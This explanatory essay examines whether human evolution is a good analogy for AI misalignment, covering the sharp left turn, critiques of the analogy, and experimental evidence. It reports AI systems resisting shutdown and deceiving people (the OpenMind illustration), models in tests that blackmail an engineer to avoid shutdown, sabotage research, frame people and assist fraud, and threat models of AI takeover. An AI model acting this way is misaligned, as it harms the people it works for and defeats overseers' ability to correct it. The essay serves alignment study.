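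Yudkowsky went much further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad, human-like abilities, will kill everyone. He argues that training a system hard on an exact, simple measure does not make it pursue that measure. His example is human evolution, "the only case we know about" in which such a process produced general intelligence. Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, but they do not pursue it.

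A single case is weak evidence about how often something happens, so Yudkowsky's argument relies largely on theoretical reasons. In *AGI Ruin* he points out that a system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, which raise its loss, so training corrects them. But if a system has a goal that agrees with the intended one in every training case, it makes no errors for training to correct. Many goals fit that description, and only one is the goal the programmers intended. Alexander adds that a blind process will settle on the first goal that works reasonably well, which is likely to be a simple one. Selection could not have made an australopithecine want more copies of its alleles (gene variants), because australopithecines had no concept of an allele. This reason is weaker for an AI that already understands what its makers want.

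In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares summarized the argument of its chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" on the *Clearer Thinking* podcast. He said that a taste for sweet and fatty food led people to eat healthily in the environment where it evolved, but then people invented Oreos and Doritos. The small difference between what people pursued and what had helped them in "training" grew large as their technology improved.

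The book also argues that outsiders could not have predicted which goals would emerge. Suppose aliens had studied human evolution closely enough to know that people would crave fat, sugar and salt. They might have expected a favourite food to be raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and would not have thought of ice cream. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, lists sucralose among the book's other examples. Sucralose is an especially good example because it tastes like sugar but lacks the calories that made the taste useful.

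The blogger Signore Galilei tested the aliens' prediction in *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025). He bought a jar of rendered bear fat and served it with honey and salt at a gathering of bloggers. All six people who filled in his survey gave it at least 7 out of 10, and two preferred it to ice cream, so the aliens would have been roughly right about what people enjoy. But he concluded that the argument still had some merit, because shops sell ice cream and not bear fat, and knowing what people would enjoy was not enough to predict what they would make. The most important question about a powerful AI is likewise what it would make.

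The claim of suddenness matters because developers might have time to notice and correct a mismatch that grew slowly. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first attempt with a system powerful enough to kill everyone. He expects many safeguards to fail together after a rapid gain in ability, and again cites human history. He estimates that modern humans had existed for about 40,000 years before they began farming, and that even farming did not break their "alignment" with reproductive fitness. Contraception and much else then arrived quickly.

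"Sudden" here means fast compared with selection. Farming began 10,000 years ago, which is about 400 generations. Even a gene with a 3% advantage needs roughly twice that long to spread through a population of 100,000. The contraceptive pill has existed for fewer than three generations. Human culture changed much faster than selection could adjust human desires. For the same thing to happen with AI, a system would have to change its abilities or its circumstances faster than its developers could retrain it.

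Soares named the predicted moment the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem*, also from 2022. It is the point at which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behaviour does not. He calls the human case his "central analogy". Apes could not have reasoned about genetic fitness, so they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Their human descendants can reason about it, but they did not start eating and having sex for its sake, and they invented condoms.

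He illustrates the turn with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains its AI in games and simulations. The AI learns to follow instructions in English, to let operators remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes able to reason well far outside its training, and it begins to resist shutdown and to deceive people when that is useful.

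Soares argues that many tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, so training keeps pushing a system towards general competence, whatever its goal. He sees no comparable force pushing its goals towards what people want. Competence can also work against good behaviour, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. He notes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about genetic fitness.

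Soares does not think an AI's good answers to moral questions before the turn are much evidence against his prediction. He admits this is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and seeing AI systems pass certain levels of ability without a turn might too.

### The maker and the made

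In 2007 Yudkowsky sided with humans over the natural selection that had made them. He enjoyed having a creator he could outwit, and in *Thou Art Godshatter* he was glad that humans had ended up with many different desires instead of the single goal of reproducing, because the alternative was a future full of efficient replicators. The argument about AI puts humans in natural selection's role as the maker, and AI in the role humans had as its creation.

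Arbital's page on daemons had already noted that the arrival of human minds was wonderful for humans but not so good for the copying of DNA. It also warned that although people turned out kinder than natural selection, this is no reason to expect a daemon produced by an AI to be kind. Natural selection has no interests, so it lost nothing when people invented condoms, but people do have interests, and an AI that outwitted them could harm them.

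*Thou Art Godshatter* attributes the fact that humans have many separate desires, rather than the single goal of reproducing, "above all" to evolution's stupidity. Yudkowsky imagines that a human engineer who built a creature able to plan would have written the intended goal into it. The people who train AI are human engineers, so his argument about AI needs another explanation for why they would fail to give it the goal they intend.

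AI developers choose what to reward rather than writing the goal themselves. Gradient descent, which has no more foresight than natural selection, then finds the parameters. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says there is no general way to put a particular goal inside a system trained like this, or to check that it is there. Soares concedes that people who can foresee the problem and change their training methods have a better chance than natural selection had, but in 2022 he thought almost nobody was working on it.

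## Does the comparison between evolution and AI training hold?

Soares concedes that evolution and AI training differ in foresight, but critics of the comparison raise further objections. Some deny that evolution had a goal for humans to depart from, and others say that humans have served that goal very well. Still others argue that training a network is too unlike evolving a brain, or that experiments on AI have made the comparison unnecessary.

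### Did evolution have a goal?

The writer Kaj Sotala argues that natural selection never aimed at genetic fitness, so humans cannot have strayed from that aim. He imagines a breeder who wants light-coloured moths and starts with 100 moths, in which 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the light variant. The breeder lets every light moth breed, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, each light copy in the first generation leaves 45 copies in the next on average, and each dark copy leaves 32.5. The light variant is therefore fitter, but the breeder wanted light moths, not fit ones, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeder favoured them.

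The traits that natural selection favours also change. Pale peppered moths were well hidden from birds in England until factory soot blackened the cities. Dark moths then did better, until the air cleared and pale ones did better again. Sotala thinks evolution selected humans for many separate traits, including the desire to have sex, to have children and to look after them, and that people still have all of these.

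He also disputes the usual story about contraception. Foragers limited their families long before the pill, often by killing newborns. Anthropologists recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of which ended in infanticide. A desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because a baby dies unless somebody wants to care for it. Sotala thinks people have always weighed children against other things they value, and still do.

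Leo Gao, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that he accepted most of these facts but still found the comparison reasonable. The moth breeder picks a colour, and his choice determines which moths are fit. In the wild, the colour that spreads is the one that helps moths survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction still matter when the favoured colour changes, so it makes sense to treat them as the target. The behaviour that AI training favours can change in the same way. A program that learns Go by playing against copies of itself may rely on a trick until its opponents learn to counter it, but training rewards it for winning throughout.

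Gao also thinks the warning about AI does not depend on evolution having had a single fixed goal, only on drives having a different effect outside the environment where they arose. Sotala agrees with this but rejects the stronger claim that human history shows AI behaviour will, by default, diverge catastrophically from what its makers intended.

Gao and Sotala disagreed about how far new behaviour can depart from old motives. Gao's example was the eradication of smallpox, which no ancient person could have attempted, although it was driven by an ancient fear of death and concern for others. Sotala answered that ancient people would have understood a story about magicians who destroyed a disease, and might have cheered. This answer is more reassuring about humans than about AI, because the ancient listeners share the magicians' motives, while the worry is that an AI's motives will differ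 from those of the people watching it.

### Eight billion humans

If evolution's measure is fitness, humans seem to have done very well by it. Jacob Cannell makes this case in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written debate with a LessWrong user called TechneMarke. He estimates that human fitness is more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. In his view, any mismatch between what brains pursue and what evolution rewards has done little harm, because human brains have remade the world and it now contains far more copies of human genes. He doesn't see childless people as a counterexample, because in many species only a small fraction of individuals ever reproduce.

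TechneMarke answered that many people knowingly choose to have fewer children than they could. Few men are eager to donate sperm, for instance. Cannell pointed out that some men go to great lengths to donate, and that a few have even committed crimes. He also mentioned Elon Musk's many children. TechneMarke replied that keen donors are rare, and that Musk could have had far more children through sperm banks.

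Soares makes a similar point by imagining that someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A creature that cared only about genetic fitness would consider this close to the best possible offer, but most people would find it abhorrent. He adds that parents who love their children would not think almost all value had been lost if the children exchanged their DNA for silicon.

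A 2026 LessWrong post suggests an answer to the silicon example. It argues that selection favours inherited traits, not the particular molecule that carries them. An animal that packed extra copies of its DNA into every cell would be no fitter. On this view, parents who want descendants like themselves want much of what selection favours. But this view does not explain why people would refuse to be killed and replaced.

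Cannell and Soares can both be right, because Cannell is measuring results and people can spread their genes very successfully while aiming at something else, which is Soares's concern. TechneMarke argues that technology gives people power to pursue whatever they want, and that larger populations have so far been a side effect. He himself hopes for a future that is no longer based on DNA. Similarly, an AI that behaved well only because good behaviour was useful to it would have an excellent record until its circumstances changed. But such a change is a forecast, and the numbers so far support Cannell.

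His optimism about AI also depends on there being many systems, so that their individual oddities average out. He compares one system taking over the world to a medieval person conquering it by magic. He gives a 50–90% chance that the world such a person created would still do reasonably well by evolution's measure. He accepts that these odds leave a high risk of disaster, but thinks a takeover by a single AI is unlikely.

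### Genomes, brains and networks

Natural selection changes genomes, which do not contain an adult's knowledge or values. A genome builds a brain with ways of learning and some built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness, and the brain then learns from experience for decades. In AI training, gradient descent adjusts the network directly. The AI researcher Quintin Pope therefore thinks that learning within a lifetime is a much closer parallel to AI training than evolution is.

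Steven Byrnes drew the same parallel in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, using a program that learns to play Pac-Man. He matches the genome to the program's code, a lifetime of learning to its training, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained player. The engineers who wrote the code take the place of evolution, which Byrnes calls "intelligent design, not evolution!"

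The modern people in the ice cream example grew up in cities, and their brains learned to like ice cream by eating it. They weren't trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. Hunter-gatherers and modern people are therefore more like two networks trained on different data than one network that behaves differently in a new place. Pope concludes that the contrast between them is no evidence of how far an AI's values will drift after training.

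He uses the same difference to argue against the sharp left turn that Soares predicts. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope attributes the sudden rise of human abilities to a kind of waste that AI training does not share. He supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second for a generation of 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Natural selection makes one step in that time. When most animals die, everything their brains have learned is lost. Humans began to pass some of their knowledge on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learned survived, Pope estimates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. The figures are guesses, and one update in a brain is not equivalent to one generation of selection, but the gap is so large that the argument could hold even if the estimate is far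 off.

AI developers do not leave a comparable reserve unused, because they put most of their computing power into training the network itself instead of training millions of small networks and deleting each one. So Pope sees no reason to expect a jump like the human one. He compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but that is no evidence that other companies' cars will.

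The essay won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which prompted Zvi Mowshowitz to write a *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. Mowshowitz argued that if the clowns had come to dominate the car market, people should learn something from that. Pope answered that evolution is not a company, so it is not evidence about how companies behave. He seems right, but Soares's argument that training favours competence over good goals does not rely on human history.

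Pope allows that progress could be very fast if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and to give developers time to run experiments.

Learning within a lifetime is not entirely reassuring either, because people's values also depart from their reward signals. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them feel blissfully certain their child was safe while the child was in danger. The pill would feel better than worrying, but they care about the child rather than the feeling. If AI training works the same way, a system may come to value something other than the reward its developers chose.

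That could be good or bad. Someone who enjoys being with friends usually comes to care about them, and developers would be happy if an AI came to care about people in that way. But the same kind of learning can also make someone a compulsive gambler. Developers have more control than evolution had, since they choose the training data and can correct individual answers. The 2026 post adds that a genome could hardly specify an abstract goal that every person would adopt, however they were raised. Evolution's failure to instill such a goal would closely parallel AI training only if developers set up a network's structure and learning rules and left the rest to chance.

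### Knowing and caring

Early humans could not aim to spread their genes because they had no concept of genes. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith points out that AI models, by contrast, first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they understand words like "honesty" and "helpfulness" before developers train them to be honest and helpful. He thinks this makes these ideas more likely to shape the models' motivations.

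The standard reply is that an AI system may understand exactly what its developers want and not care. People now understand genetic fitness, and they still use condoms. But people had their desires long before they understood fitness, while an AI model understands the intended goal before developers finish shaping its behaviour. The human case therefore shows that understanding a goal is not enough to replace old desires. It is weaker evidence about whether training can build new desires around a goal the system already understands.

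Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have tested something close to this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Models that remembered more of the constitution tended to behave better, including on a test of whether they would resort to blackmail. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests they had not fully adopted the character they could describe.

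### Evidence from AI systems

The 2026 post mainly argues that the comparison is out of date. It grants that evolution may have been a reasonable guide in 2005, but says that researchers can now study AI systems directly. Similarly, someone predicting the casualties of a particular war could start from the average of past wars, but should mostly ignore that average once they know which countries are fighting and with what weapons.

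A character in Zack M. Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* raises a related objection, that people train networks for very specific tasks all the time, so experience flatly contradicts the idea that training for something never produces it. That is true, but networks can also learn the wrong thing without anyone noticing during training.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully and ran to the far right, often passing the coin on the way. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce during training. When given more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use.

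These agents behaved like the one in Hubinger's imagined maze, which pursued red things instead of doors. The experiments showed that the failure happens in real networks, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on an example from biology. Putting the coin in random places in some of the training levels made the agents go for it more often, but the researchers could add those levels only because they already knew what the agents had got wrong.

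Large language models can fail in more elaborate settings. In one fictional test, a model working as an email assistant learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and that he is having an affair. It can blackmail him to stop the shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues used this test and two others, in which a model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. They then trained copies of it on different kinds of examples:

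| Training examples | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations like those in the tests | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| An AI gives careful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last result is the most striking, because the advice was much less like the tests than the other examples were. It also took only 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, while examples that resembled the tests took about 85 million to get the same result. The advice also improved results on a broader set of automated checks for bad behaviour, which the examples like the tests did not.

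An AI can pass a familiar test without behaving better elsewhere, which is what the comparison with evolution would suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on examples like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The advice results show that training can also carry over to very different situations, though the comparison with evolution doesn't suggest how to achieve that.

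The blackmail also has a different cause from a sweet tooth. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for liking sugar, but there is no sign in this case that training had rewarded the model for blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that safety training had not prepared the model for such situations, so it fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI, many of them science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

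Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also found that improvements could carry over. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had good measures of all ten problems, but developers may have no measure for a problem they have not noticed. New problems continue to appear. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report that leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud in some cases.

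Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less encouraging in December 2026, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the advice experiment, which showed only that good generalization is possible. Lindsey also warned that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to see why they behave as they do.

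The 2026 post is right that these experiments are better evidence about AI than evolution is. But they concern systems that people can still test and correct, and Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about systems where that would not be possible. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

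### Could an AI with alien motives be safe?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training will give AI systems strange drives, and that a superintelligent system acting on them would leave nothing people value. Carlsmith accepts that the drives may be strange, and that a system which reshaped the whole future around slightly wrong values would probably make that future worthless. But he thinks developers should build a system that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power, rather than one meant to run the future.

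Such a refusal depends on how the system judges an action, not on what future it wants. An honest person may refuse to tell a lie even if this means telling five lies later, because they consider whether this action is a lie, not how to minimize the total number of lies. An AI that refused to seize power for a similar reason would not need to share human hopes for the distant future. Its idea of honesty might not even need to match the human one exactly, as long as it led to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the system met.

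Carlsmith compares an AI following instructions to one recognizing cats. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would, and specially altered pictures can fool them, but they still identify most new photographs correctly. He thinks an AI could follow instructions just as reliably, even if its reasons were strange.

A powerful AI's mistakes, however, might do much more harm than a classifier's mislabeled photograph, and Carlsmith agrees that the AI would have to be far more reliable. The comparison also assumes that the system is not pretending to be safe during testing, which a cat classifier has no reason to do. Even an honest system could cause trouble if it worked hard towards a long-term goal. If it were told to make money and never lie, it might find a harmful way to make money without lying. If its makers gave the rule against lying too much weight, it might become too cautious to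 be useful.

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he published the essay, is most hopeful about systems capable enough to help with safety research but not capable enough to take over easily. He thinks relying on strange motives to restrain AI systems smarter than humans would be extremely dangerous. He gives this approach better odds of working than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but shares their alarm that anyone might have to try it.
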